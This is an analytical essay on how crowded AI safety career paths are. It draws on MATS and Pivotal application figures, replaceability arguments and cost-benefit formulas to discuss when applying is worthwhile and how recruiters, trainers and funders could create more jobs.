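A fellow at a large programme displaces the marginal admit, the last person to get a place, rather than the second-best applicant, who gets in anyway. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for Summer 2026. If MATS selected perfectly and ability followed a bell curve, the marginal admit would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the average fellow about 2.0. The average fellow would therefore add about 0.4 standard deviations, and the best fellow nearly 2.

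Near the cut-off, each applicant differs very little from the next. R-bloggers' *Maximal spacing around order statistics* shows that at the top of a large normal sample, the gap between second and third is about half the gap between first and second, the gap between third and fourth is about a third of it, and so on. At MATS, the 126th and 127th applicants would differ by about 0.004 standard deviations. 80,000 Hours once spoke to an employer that was hiring ten people at once and had trouble telling its candidates apart, as this pattern predicts.

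Selection errors change how much each fellow adds. If the correlation between scores and ability is 0.5, the last person admitted is on average only 0.8 standard deviations above the applicant average, and the average fellow is 1.0 above it. A fellow whose true ability is 2.0 above it then adds 1.2, three times as much as under perfect selection, because the programme is worse at finding a good replacement. But about four in ten fellows would be less able than the average person at the cut-off, and their places would, on average, have gone to someone better. Applicants cannot easily tell whether they would be better or worse than their replacement.

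These figures pool all MATS applicants, although mentors choose separately and most take only one or two fellows. The only applicant who knows a mentor's subject may be far harder to replace than their rank in the whole pool suggests. If one of ten equally qualified finalists in a stream withdrew, the mentor would lose very little.

### Whether someone else would have filled the place

All the calculations so far assume that someone else would have filled the place. If the employer would have left it empty instead, the next candidate's ability is irrelevant and the person hired adds the full value of their work.

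Even a small chance that a post would otherwise stay empty can account for most of the value an applicant adds. Suppose the runner-up would do 90% as much good work as the first choice. If the employer would certainly hire the runner-up, the first choice adds 10% of the value of their own work. If there is a 20% chance that the post would stay empty, the first choice adds 28% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10%), and 20 of those 28 percentage points come from the chance of an empty post.

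If an employer can't hire its first choice, it may be sensible to leave the job unfilled. In the 2024 survey, the median value employers placed on a second-choice junior candidate was about $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of hiring one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes generalist jobs for which hundreds apply and almost none are suitable, so the same may be true there. A junior research post with 20 good finalists is much less likely to go unfilled.

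A good applicant could also cause a programme to expand. If a fellowship has money and mentors to spare but too few people above its bar, one more suitable applicant means one more fellow. MATS planned 120 places for Summer 2026 and made 126 offers, so that round's size seems to have depended more on its plans than on how good the applicants were. The effect could be larger over several years. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year to expand its capacity, and having many strong applicants presumably helps persuade donors to fund more places. It is hard to credit any one applicant with much of that growth.

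Employers that are short of supervisors may be less able to expand. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* (80,000 Hours, 2018) described small organisations as having a limited number of hiring slots a year. When slots are fixed, a better hire is very valuable, but the organisation must still turn away good people. This helps explain why leaders hired slowly even though they said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. They had already found, trained and come to trust those employees, so their answers overstate what a new applicant would be worth.

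### What happens to the people who miss out

The runner-up for a job usually finds something else to do. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) criticised the "Simple Analysis" of replaceability, which compares a person only with their immediate replacement. If not hired, the replacement may take another job and displace someone there, who displaces someone else. Todd's "Sophisticated Analysis" adds up the effects along the whole chain.

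In a hypothetical field, four candidates compete for three equally important posts. Ana would produce 10 units of useful work a year in any of the posts, Ben 9, Chloe 8 and Dev 7. If Ana doesn't apply, the other three fill the posts and produce 24 units a year. If she joins, Ben and Chloe each move to a different post and Dev doesn't get one.

| What happens to Dev | Total output | What Ana adds |
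|---|---|---|
| He does nothing useful | 27 | 3 |
| He does work worth 4 units in another field | 31 | 7 |
| He takes a fourth post that would have stayed empty | 34 | 10 |

The Simple Analysis compares Ana with Ben and puts her contribution at 1. The correct figure depends on Dev, whom Ana may never have heard of:

what a person adds = their own output − output of the last person displaced + what that person does instead

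The value of any useful work Ana gave up to join should also be subtracted from the total. The formula assumes that people are equally productive in every post, which is too simple when one person specializes in chip exports and another in interpretability. If each person moves to a post that suits them less, the losses add up along the chain.

A chain of displacement is more likely to add a worker to the field when displaced people often find empty posts and rarely leave the field. Suppose each displaced person has a 30% chance of filling a post that would have stayed empty, a 50% chance of displacing someone else and a 20% chance of leaving. The chain then displaces two people on average, and the chance that the field gains a worker is 60% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2)). If only 5% find empty posts and 35% leave, that chance falls to 12.5%. The second case is probably closer for newcomers seeking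 mentored research places, and the first may be closer for people who can work without supervision.

A displaced person may also have different priorities from the person hired. *Replaceability with differing priorities* argues that when someone takes a post another person would have filled about as well, the main effect may be more work on the displaced person's priorities. If the runner-up for a policy job goes to work on pandemic preparedness, the successful candidate has indirectly added a worker to that field, which will disappoint them if they care only about AI but not if they value both problems. A runner-up for a safety research post could also take a job making AI models more powerful. The person hired may then have indirectly done harm, depending on who would otherwise have taken that second job.

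Donating, or taking a post that would otherwise stay empty, avoids most of this uncertainty. *Replaceability with differing priorities* therefore finds a stronger case for earning money to donate than Todd's Sophisticated Analysis alone would suggest. But that case also depends on what the donations buy, since in a field short of supervisors, more money for junior posts might only create more vacancies.

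### The value of applying and the value of being hired

Most applicants are never hired, so one more application is worth much less than one more hire. If the extra applicant is typical, the employer's average gain is the chance that this person is hired, multiplied by how much better they are than whoever would otherwise have been hired. The table assumes that applicants' ability follows a bell curve, that employers always pick the best applicants, and that every place is filled.

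| Pool, including the newcomer | Chance of a place | Gain if taken, in standard deviations | Average gain from one more application |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post, 10 applicants | 10% | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| One post, 100 applicants | 1% | 0.36 | 0.0036 |
| One post, 1,000 applicants | 0.1% | 0.29 | 0.0003 |
| 126 places, 2,203 applicants | 5.7% | 0.43 | 0.024 |

Adding a typical applicant to the MATS pool helps about 80 times as much as adding one to a pool of 1,000 applicants for a single job. The number of applicants alone is a poor guide to whether one more is worthwhile, because the number of places matters just as much.

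The value of each additional applicant falls more slowly when ability has a long-tailed distribution. 80,000 Hours suggests that the 1,000th applicant could be almost as useful as the 100th if ability varies enough. Under the Pareto distribution used earlier, the 1,000th adds about a fifth as much as the 100th, compared with less than a tenth under a bell curve.

Reviewing applications also takes time. Suppose one standard deviation of ability is worth 20% of a person's working time, or 360 hours in a year of 1,800 hours, and that selection has a correlation of 0.5 with ability. Another typical application is then worth about 40 minutes of review for a one-year post with 100 applicants, three minutes for one with 1,000 applicants, and about 70 minutes for a 12-week fellowship the size of MATS. The 20% is invented, and the calculation treats a reviewer's hour as equal in value to a new fellow's.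 An experienced researcher's hour is probably worth more, which would lower all three review times.

An applicant with no realistic chance takes up reviewers' time and adds nothing, but one strong applicant in a crowded round may be worth more to the employer than hundreds of typical ones.

A commenter on the 2018 post by 80,000 Hours thought people should certainly apply for the most competitive jobs, because each serious application raises the expected quality of whoever is hired, but should not give up a good job to do so. His example was a 23-year-old management consultant who hears that these organisations need good people, leaves a promising career and ends up applying for job after job. Her applications might help employers slightly while taking up years of her time.

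### Whether everyone should choose the same career

Career advice that ranks the world's problems can send too many people towards the top of the list. In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan criticise this way of choosing. Argmax is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and in an argmax community everyone goes into whichever career ranks first.

Gavin and Jan argue that choosing the top-ranked option works for one person or one donation but badly for a whole community. As more people enter a field, each adds less, especially if the number of mentors and operations staff doesn't grow at the same rate. The top-ranked career will also suit many people badly. The ranking itself is uncertain, and the top option is more likely than the others to be overrated. When two options are close, small changes in the estimates can make people switch back and forth, and Gavin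 and Jan say some people have lost years this way.

They propose that the community spread itself out using something like a softmax, which gives every option a share:

share of option i = exp(value of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(value ÷ T) over all options

The temperature, T, represents uncertainty. If three careers have estimated values of 10, 9 and 8, then 67%, 24% and 9% of people go into them at a temperature of 1, and 40%, 33% and 27% at a temperature of 5. As the temperature approaches zero, the first career's share approaches 100%. The community should start with a high temperature and lower it as it learns more. Someone in the second-ranked career can therefore be doing exactly what the community needs, even if everybody agrees on the ranking.

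The case for spreading people across fields is stronger than the case for using softmax to do it. Suppose the value of a field grows with the logarithm of its workforce, so that the next person adds value equal to the field's importance divided by the number of people already there. If AI safety is three times as important as each of two other fields, and each newcomer joins whichever field gains most from one more person, the community ends up with 60% in AI safety and 20% in each of the others. People reach this split by choosing the best option at the margin, without softmax. Gavin and Jan accept that this "enlightened argmax", which also allows for personal fit and shortages of mentors, would give good results. But they doubt that people can work out the best option for themselves, and think that many follow 80,000 Hours' ranking with small adjustments for fit.

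Delay makes this worse because training for research takes years, so thousands of people can respond to the same shortage before any of them reaches the job market. A ranking that was right when they started may be wrong by the time they finish. Up-to-date figures on applicants and vacancies would help more than a better formula.

In *Two views on impact*, Brewer describes a related disagreement about individual careers. On one view, people should identify a few important areas and then follow their own strengths and opportunities. On the other, they should choose mainly by the marginal value of work in each area and give personal fit less weight. Crowding supports the first view when the areas are close in importance, since being unusually good at something can easily outweigh a small difference between them. If AI safety were ten times as valuable at the margin as anything else, even someone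 with a mediocre fit for it might do more good there than elsewhere.

The main reply to Gavin and Jan is that too few people work on AI safety. One commenter feared that readers would take the post as proof that fewer people should enter the field, and thought that people still underestimate the risk or find the work intimidating. Another thought that too few people in the world work on alignment, but too large a share of effective altruists do. A third had the impression that whole areas of effective altruism were making little progress because their best people kept leaving for AI. Gavin said he and Jan both spend most of their time on AI.

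These positions are more compatible than they sound. AI safety has perhaps 1,100 to 1,500 full-time workers, which is tiny for a problem they consider among the most serious in the world, but it could still be taking too many people from other small fields. Even if the world needs ten times as many people in AI safety, another applicant for an oversubscribed fellowship adds little to the total unless the fellowship adds a place. Someone who can supervise newcomers, start an organisation or raise money for one can add several places.

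## Deciding where to apply and what else to consider

An application that will probably fail can still be worth making if it takes a few hours and a place would be worth thousands of pounds. Pivotal, which runs the nine-week fellowship in London, has published a calculator to help people decide whether to apply. On its figures, applying is worthwhile for a student with a 2% chance of a place, but a well-paid professional with a 10% chance has almost nothing to gain. Longer applications are harder to justify. Some people would do better to try another way into the field or spend a few years outside it first.

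### What an application is worth

In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, staff at Pivotal treat an application as a bet:

expected value = chance of a place × (stipend and expenses + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

When Pivotal published the formula, the stipend was £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows, and Pivotal valued free travel, accommodation and meals at about £1,500. Applicants must estimate the value of the other benefits themselves, including mentorship, contacts and whatever good they expect to do. The alternative is what they would otherwise earn or achieve during the fellowship. The value of information is the value of what an applicant learns from applying, even if rejected, and Pivotal sets it at a token £10. The cost of applying is the hours it takes multiplied by the value of the applicant's time per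 hour.

Pivotal gives figures for two invented applicants, an undergraduate who needs four hours to apply and a professional who needs two or three hours. The last three rows of the table follow from the formula.

| | Undergraduate | Professional, three hours | Professional, two hours | Professional, three hours, senior stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a place | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Stipend and expenses | £7,500 | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
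| Other benefits | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Value of the alternative | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 | £120 | £180 |
| Gain from a place | £12,500 | £1,500 | £1,500 | £3,500 |
| Expected value | +£180 | −£20 | +£40 | +£180 |
| Break-even chance | 0.6% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The professional's result depends mostly on the salary they would give up. Earning £16,000 in nine weeks equals about £92,000 a year. Someone on £45,000 a year would give up only about £7,800, which would make the same three-hour application worth about £800.

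It also depends on the applicant's guess at what the other benefits are worth. If the professional valued them at £8,500 instead of £10,000, a place would leave them no better off, so applying would not be worthwhile even if acceptance were certain. Pivotal regards these benefits as the largest part of a fellowship's value but says they are very hard to estimate.

The same reasoning applies to each extra mentor on the form. Pivotal estimated that answering one mentor's questions took 15 to 90 minutes. At 90 minutes, the extra answers cost the undergraduate £30 and are worthwhile if they raise the chance of a place by at least a quarter of a percentage point. They cost the professional £90 and would have to raise that chance by at least six percentage points.

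Pivotal's advice favours applying. Pivotal tells people who feel that a "don't apply" result is wrong to trust their gut and apply, and people who doubt an "apply" result to trust the numbers. Pivotal benefits from having more applicants to choose from, and its formula doesn't count the time reviewers spend. But it does give an example of someone who probably shouldn't apply, a person with a 1% chance and a very strong alternative job, who values an hour at £100 and is unsure about a career in AI safety. If the form took this person three hours, a place would have to be worth £29,000 more than the alternative to justify applying.

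### What the formula leaves out

One reader who had found the low acceptance rates demotivating replied that the case against applying was stronger than Pivotal's calculation suggested. The reader expected some applicants to have a good chance and most to have almost none. Pivotal had already warned that an applicant's chances may differ from the overall acceptance rate, but unequal chances also affect how long it makes sense to keep trying.

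Suppose a fifth of applicants each have a 17.5% chance of acceptance and the rest have none. Someone who can't tell which group they are in has the average chance, 3.5%, on their first application. After five rejections from similar programmes, they are more likely to be in the group with no chance, so their chance on the next application falls to 1.5%. After eleven rejections it is 0.5%, just below the undergraduate's break-even point. This assumes that the applicant doesn't improve and that the programmes make independent decisions, which is only partly true.

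The reader also pointed out that many people spend all the energy they have on applications, so time spent on one form leaves less for others. Pivotal answered that applicants should include this in the value they put on their time, and that what they would do during the fellowship matters more because it covers over 100 times as many hours. Both points are reasonable, but the answer helps only people who value their time correctly. If an hour on a different application would bring an expected gain of £50, the undergraduate should use £50 an hour in the formula instead of £20, which gives the four-hour application an expected value of £60.

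Pivotal also accepted the correction that applicants who count the contacts and experience they would gain from the fellowship should count those they would gain from their job too.

Rejections often carry no feedback, which limits what an applicant can learn. The reader therefore preferred openings where an interview was likely. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* supports this preference. It describes one person who reached the third round at MATS and received long, personal comments on a work test, much of which a language model had written, while a few organisations sent only some generic sentences.

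What applicants learn from an early application can help them for the rest of the season. If an early application had a 10% chance of revealing a problem that would make another 60 hours of applications fail, the undergraduate would save time worth £120 on average, more than the first application cost. Pivotal thought the value of this information was usually too small to matter, which may be true of a single application but not of a whole season.

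Repeated rejection is also discouraging. Pivotal suggested adjusting the value placed on an hour of the applicant's time, to perhaps £5 for someone who enjoys applying and £200 for someone who hates it. This adjustment can matter more than the applicant's chance of a place. At £200 an hour, the undergraduate's gain of £180 becomes a loss of £540, while at £5 the professional's loss of £20 becomes a gain of £145.

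Last year's acceptance rates may also overstate an applicant's current chances. Kairos reports that SPAR, its part-time programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If the number of places had stayed the same, the average chance of acceptance would have fallen by 60%. Kairos says many of the new applications seem weaker and strong ones increased more slowly, so a strong applicant's chance probably fell by less.

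### How much time to spend

Pivotal's application is short, and the result changes for longer ones. Another applicant kept a record of one season, which included 22 hours on MATS. The table applies the formula to four of the programmes in that record, assuming that a place at any of the four would be worth as much to Pivotal's two invented applicants as a place at Pivotal.

| Programme | Hours recorded | Chance the undergraduate needs | Chance the professional needs |
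|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 3.5 | 0.5% | 13% |
| LASR Labs | 4, before the final interview | 0.6% | 15% |
| Astra | 15.5, reusing the MATS coding test | 2.4% | 61% |
| MATS | 22 | 3.4% | 87% |

With a 2% chance of getting in, the undergraduate would lose £180 on average by spending 22 hours applying to MATS, and would gain £180 on average by applying to Pivotal. This comparison undervalues MATS, which pays a higher stipend and lasts longer. But the professional would also give up more salary during a longer fellowship.

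Few applicants have to spend all 22 hours, because MATS now leaves the longest parts of its application until after its central screening. If each part takes as long as before and applicants drop out at the same rates as in Summer 2026, the average applicant spends about 11 hours. With 11 hours instead of 22, the undergraduate with a 2% chance gains about £30 instead of losing £180. When a process has several stages, applicants should decide at each one whether to continue, counting only the hours still to come.

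At the other extreme, GovAI's job advertisement *Hiring Associate* describes the problem of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. If every applicant had the same 0.2% chance, the undergraduate should spend at most an hour and 45 minutes on the form.

Applying to several programmes takes less work than the sum of the separate estimates, because many applications have similar questions and applicants can reuse good answers. But each extra application is worth a little less, since a person can accept only one full-time place. The formula assumes that a successful applicant has no better offer.

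### Whether other routes are less crowded

There are no good figures for applicants per place on any route, so people who struggle to get a fellowship, and are often told to try something less competitive, can't easily tell which routes are. Most of the evidence comes from employers, and a job can be hard to get even when employers are short of suitable people.

| Route | Evidence of less competition | Main barrier |
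|---|---|---|
| Operations and other generalist work | Employers say few applicants are suitable, but hundreds apply | Contacts, knowledge of the field and a record employers recognise |
| Research management | Employers report a shortage; no applicant numbers | Management skill and familiarity with research |
| Security | Strong demand at AI companies; few training programmes | Professional security experience |
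| Grantmaking | A large funder received too few applications | Often several years of relevant work |
| Founding an organisation | Funders are looking for founders | Credibility, money and tolerance of risk |
| Government service | Employers want people with political experience; no applicant numbers | Location and citizenship, sometimes a clearance or degree |
| Writing directly to researchers | Accounts from people who recommend it; no success rates | A specific, useful offer, usually without pay |
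| Gaining seniority elsewhere | Employers want experienced outsiders | Several years, with no guarantee of entry |

#### Operations and other generalist work

Generalists have far fewer training places than researchers. People who run programmes in the field counted about seven non-research fellowships, with roughly 300 fellows a year. That is one or two fellows for each operations job listed in a year on the field's main job board, compared with five or six research fellows for each technical research job. But most generalist applicants never did a fellowship, so this comparison leaves out most of the competition. The same people say that often no more than five applicants for a non-research post meet the core requirements.

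Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, gives an applicant's view in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. Over six months she redesigned one organisation's events page and another's entire website without pay. She also took two careers calls, attended a conference in London and finished a short course, while treating her paid work like a side project. Several people told her the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no contract.

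Another person who replied had been looking for an operations role for over six months and had been unemployed for 15 months. A third argued that if demand for generalists were so high, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job, and that people should say the field needs "highly skilled generalists". These accounts come from people still looking for work, and those who found it quickly had less reason to reply. Still, they show that encouragement from people in the field is weak evidence that a job will follow.

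Contacts seem to matter a great deal. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline* draws on eight accounts from staff at AI safety organisations, all but one of which stated or implied that personal connections were the most common way to hire generalists. One small research organisation had solved its latest operations problem with a referral and saw no shortage of generalists. The interviewers were themselves trying to enter the field as generalists, which they acknowledge makes them more likely to see a problem.

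For operations jobs, the interviewee with the most hiring experience valued a nonprofit background more than one in AI safety, and employers relied heavily on work tests. An administrator who has run a charity's finances may therefore have better prospects than a recent graduate who has taken every introductory AI safety course. Junior people face a further obstacle. One commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* suggested that poor operations work can damage an organisation, whereas a poor research project mostly wastes a mentor's time.

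#### Research management, security and government

Research managers often come from past fellowship cohorts, so this route may favour former fellows over people hoping to avoid the competition for fellowships. Employers in the eight accounts disagreed about how much that background matters. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without experience close to research, while another thought an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks. An outsider would do well to ask employers their view before spending hours on a work test.

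Security is more promising for people who already work in it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that regulators and other public institutions need security expertise too, so the jobs aren't all at AI companies. Learning security from scratch to enter AI safety is riskier, because AI systems may have taken over much of the work by the time a beginner is ready.

Government jobs have requirements, such as citizenship, that some applicants cannot meet. For those who are eligible, these requirements rule out many rivals. Employers often expect hands-on experience from an internship in a government institution, and an internship is a fairly low-commitment way to find out whether the work suits someone. There are no figures showing that competition for these internships is lighter.

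#### Grantmaking and founding

Grantmaking has the most direct evidence of a shortage of applicants. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that Coefficient Giving plans to give more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from over $400 million in 2025.

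The advertised need may not extend to newcomers. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want to work for them. A former grantmaker answered that the jobs needed fairly senior people focused on AI safety, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought the advertisements should say so. However, Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, has written that even junior grantmakers can help develop the organization's strategy. Applying is probably still worthwhile for junior people who know the field well, but they shouldn't count on an offer.

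Grantmaking is also a poor fit for some people. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by someone who did the job for two and a half years, describes the career as underrated but warns that grantmakers can't go deep into a subject, get little visible credit and often have to say no.

Founders are also in demand. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a funder advertised for recruiters to headhunt them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving has had much of its success with people from outside its immediate networks, but these people had built large organisations. Żurek sees a trap for those who haven't, because incubators and funders want evidence of credibility, and the usual way to get it is through the same selective research programmes. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She guesses that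 people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, and that perhaps only a few have much impact.

#### Writing directly to researchers

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends offering help instead of waiting to be accepted by a programme. Its author changed approach after about seven months of focusing on job and fellowship applications. It suggests choosing a risk, finding out who is working on the best ways to reduce it, and sending them a specific offer of help. The offer can be as small as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website. One volunteer helped so reliably that the person in charge handed him the organisation that runs AISafety.com.

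An aspiring researcher can instead send a potential mentor a short research proposal, ideally through someone they both know. Most of these proposals will also fail. A successful one leads to mentorship without a long selection process, but usually without a stipend, structure or group of peers. The 22 hours that one MATS application took would be enough to prepare four or five proposals, and some of the work would still be useful if nobody replied.

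The approach works less well in policy. One reader pointed out that lobbying is difficult without the right network and credentials, and that an ignorant advocate can do harm. The approach also favours people who can afford to work unpaid. Marais had heard of newcomers being exploited because they need unpaid work to get paid work and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. A short project with an agreed end date would limit that risk.

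#### Gaining seniority elsewhere

A commenter on *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* advised a rejected student to build skills outside the field and apply again later. Interviews with employers support this advice. Several said that an experienced professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. One senior hire with no AI safety experience learned quickly and made their organisation much more efficient. A reader with a little management experience in the field doubted that weeks were enough without a lot of individual mentoring.

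Senior people can still struggle to get noticed, as the experienced career changers in this year's interviews found. The wait before moving into AI safety may matter even more. A six-year plan makes little sense for someone who expects AI to become dangerous within three years, but it can suit someone who thinks the field will still need managers and security specialists in the 2030s. The best jobs to take in the meantime pay well and would be worth having even if the person never moved into AI safety.

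### Setting a limit on time and money

It is easier to limit the hours spent on applications before the season starts than after several rejections. A limit of 60 hours, for example, allows six hours a week for ten weeks, which many people can manage alongside a job. Applicants who reach the limit can compare their position with where they were at the start of the season. Reaching interviews or final rounds is a reason to try again. If every application failed at the first screen, another season with the same CV is unlikely to go better, and the next 60 hours would be better spent on a project, a missing skill or a different route.

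Applicants who expect to move up gradually should also apply to some easier programmes. A part-time project can lead to a workshop paper, which they can add to their next application. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* notes that workshop papers are easier to publish than main-conference papers but count for less.

The limit on money should include a reserve for finding an ordinary job. One reader of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended having at least six months more savings than a person plans to use, and preferably a year. The time available is then:

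months available = savings ÷ monthly spending − months in reserve

Someone with £18,000 in savings who spends £1,500 a month can live on them for 12 months, but to keep six months' spending in reserve, they should start looking for other work after six months. Those six months may cover only one application round at programmes that recruit twice a year. Someone who leaves a job before receiving an offer can use up much of that time waiting, since a fellowship may start more than four months after its application deadline.

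Savings also affect how well Pivotal's formula applies, because it counts every pound equally. Pivotal itself warns that a lower income is very different for someone who will save a little less and someone who will be unable to pay rent. People with dependants or large debts should probably rule out any option that could leave them short of money, however high its expected value. Readers of the same post advised people in that position to put earning first, and warned students that dropping out could leave them with debts and no degree.

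A fallback helps only if it is still available when the person needs it. Keeping one available may mean staying in a job until a written offer arrives, asking for unpaid leave for a nine-week fellowship, or finishing a degree while doing a part-time project. For someone with no job to return to, it means applying for ordinary work while they can still afford to turn down a bad offer.

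## What recruiters, trainers and funders could change

Applicants can improve their own chances, but often only at the expense of other applicants. The organisations that recruit, train and fund people can change how many applicants end up working in the field. So far they have mostly added fellowship places, which does little by itself to raise that number if employers are short of supervisors. They could also train people for jobs that stay unfilled, help start new organisations, do more for the people they reject, or attract fewer newcomers.

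### How widening one stage lengthens the next queue

Suppose 1,800 newcomers a year apply for 600 fellowship places, and employers have 300 jobs a year for former fellows. Half of the people who miss a fellowship try again the next year, as do half of the former fellows who miss a job. The rest give up. Once the numbers settle, the size of each queue is:

people in the queue = (newcomers − share who retry × places) ÷ (1 − share who retry)

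This gives 3,000 fellowship applicants a year. The 600 people who finish a fellowship each year are the newcomers to the job market, so 900 former fellows compete for the 300 jobs.

| Change | Fellowship applicants | Share who get a place | Former fellows seeking junior jobs | Seekers per junior job | People hired each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3,000 | 20% | 900 | 3.0 | 300 |
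| Twice as many newcomers | 6,600 | 9% | 900 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 300 more fellowship places | 2,700 | 33% | 1,500 | 5.0 | 300 |
| 150 more jobs | 3,000 | 20% | 750 | 1.7 | 450 |
| 300 more places and 150 more jobs | 2,700 | 33% | 1,350 | 3.0 | 450 |
| 50 of the 600 places train research managers, each of whom lets an employer hire three more juniors | 3,000 | 20% | 650 | 1.4 | 500 |

Adding 300 fellowship places makes the fellowships much easier to enter but doesn't increase the number of people who get jobs. In both the first and third rows, 1,500 people a year give up. The extra places only change when they give up, with 600 leaving after completing a fellowship instead of 300.

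The example is too pessimistic about expansion in one respect, because it assumes a fixed number of hires. A larger group of fellows might include someone good enough for a post that an employer would otherwise leave empty. Employers would also have more people to choose from, so the 300 they hired should be somewhat better.

### Adding fellowship places

MATS began its first autumn cohort in 2026 as part of a move to three fellowships a year. If each cohort had 120 fellows, the number planned for summer 2026, MATS would train 360 people a year, more than half the roughly 630 researchers it says it has supported so far.

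Anthropic's fellowship has grown even faster, from a pilot for 10 to 15 people to more than 200 fellows in total. Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot, but the programme now lasts four months, so a mentor who can take one fellow at a time could supervise three a year instead of two.

These programmes have expanded despite the shortage of supervisors, partly because a mentor commits to a fellow for only a few months, while an employer may have to supervise a new hire for years. MATS also has more volunteers than it wants, and accepted only 27% of those who applied to mentor in Winter 2025–26. But Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows.

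Fellowships run by AI companies may bring in new mentors. OpenAI staff mentor the company's fellows, who must produce something substantial such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, according to Help Net Security. But OpenAI's safety team also runs a MATS stream, so some of these mentors may not be new.

A larger programme can help employers even if it brings nobody new into the field. Employers who trust its selection spend less time searching, and could estimate the saving by asking hiring managers how much work it would have taken to find the same person themselves. Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get people into AI safety careers faster, not to take only people who would never have been hired without it, though he says many of its former fellows fit that description.

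The stipend and computing budget for one Autumn 2026 fellow come to about $30,000 over ten weeks, before housing, meals, travel and staff. Fellows who leave a job or interrupt a degree may lose more than that if employers then can't hire them. Adding junior places is easiest to justify when a programme's graduates fill jobs that would otherwise stay empty, which placement rates alone can't show.

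Expansion also affects which research gets done. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* claims that MATS has dropped nearly all its mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people who work on easier, useless ones. The comment gives no examples, and researchers disagree about which problems are real. But a programme that needs many three-month projects has a reason to favour subjects that divide easily into them.

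### Training people for the posts that stay empty

In the last row of the table, 50 training places have a larger effect than 300 extra research places, because the 50 people trained can supervise others. Several new programmes target people who might fill gaps such as the shortage of supervisors, though most are too recent to have results.

MATS's founding and field-building track is for people who want to start organisations or bring others into the field. The Generator Residency is for generalists, and Larkin lists two programmes that have already come out of it: M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. Both serve groups that employers say they need, but they add training places, and it is too early to tell how many participants will find work.

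The Anthropic Residency is a paid research placement for established technical leaders. According to Larkin, it lasts six weeks to six months, and applications close on 22 November. Someone who has run a technical team may need only a few months to learn about safety research, whereas a new graduate may need years to become a supervisor. But a placement that consists mainly of research could turn a good manager into another researcher. Former residents might also stay at Anthropic instead of joining a smaller organisation with a worse shortage.

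MATS's residency for experienced researchers has three tracks. The Bridge track is for people with research experience in a neighbouring field, the Anchor track is for those who want two years as staff researchers instead of a PhD or postdoc, and the Incubation track is for people founding a research agenda or an organisation. The Bridge track excludes beginners but is open to former MATS fellows who temporarily can't join a leading AI company. The residency may let them keep working while they wait for a job.

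A year of the residency costs $155,000 to $285,000 in salary alone, as much as the stipends and computing budgets of five to nine autumn fellows. The higher cost could be worthwhile if residents go on to supervise others or start organisations. If they mostly pursue their own research, the residency adds experienced researchers but does little for less experienced applicants.

Retraining people for a hard-to-fill role works only if employers will then hire them. Many generalist jobs already attract hundreds of applicants, so moving recent graduates from research into operations could leave them competing for other crowded jobs. Programmes should ask employers which past applicants they would have hired after three more months of training, and design the training around the answers. If employers wanted ten years of experience, a short fellowship would not help.

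Employers can also do more to attract experienced people, without training anyone, by writing clearer job advertisements. In this year's interviews with career changers, five described advertisements that combined several functions, and four said organisations used job titles and terms that didn't match those in other industries. A charity's finance director may never find a suitable post if it is advertised under an unfamiliar title. Rewriting an advertisement takes an hour or two, and the employer can then check whether more people with the right experience apply.

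### Starting more organisations

A founder can create several jobs at once. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field gives founders and field-builders too little status compared with researchers. He reports that mentor applications to MATS grow by 50% a year and fellow applications grow even faster, while the number of researchers working in the field grows by only 25%. At 25% a year, the field would be six times as large after eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times as large by then, which would require growth of 33% to 78% a year.

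The gap may be smaller than he thinks. The public tally of people in the field, which includes governance, grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, fast enough to grow tenfold in seven years. But that growth depended partly on new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme, so one fellowship place may have led to every job Apollo has since created.

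Kidd thinks the people most worried about catastrophic risk are unlikely to start companies because they tend to be sceptical and cautious. He also blames grantmakers for slowing the growth of young organisations. In his account, an influential 2022 memo warned that building a mass movement would lower the field's quality, while the leading AI companies went on to double or triple in size each year. He wants funders to invite proposals for new organisations and give examples of what they would like to see. Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he is a founder himself, and says many of his claims have less support than he would like.

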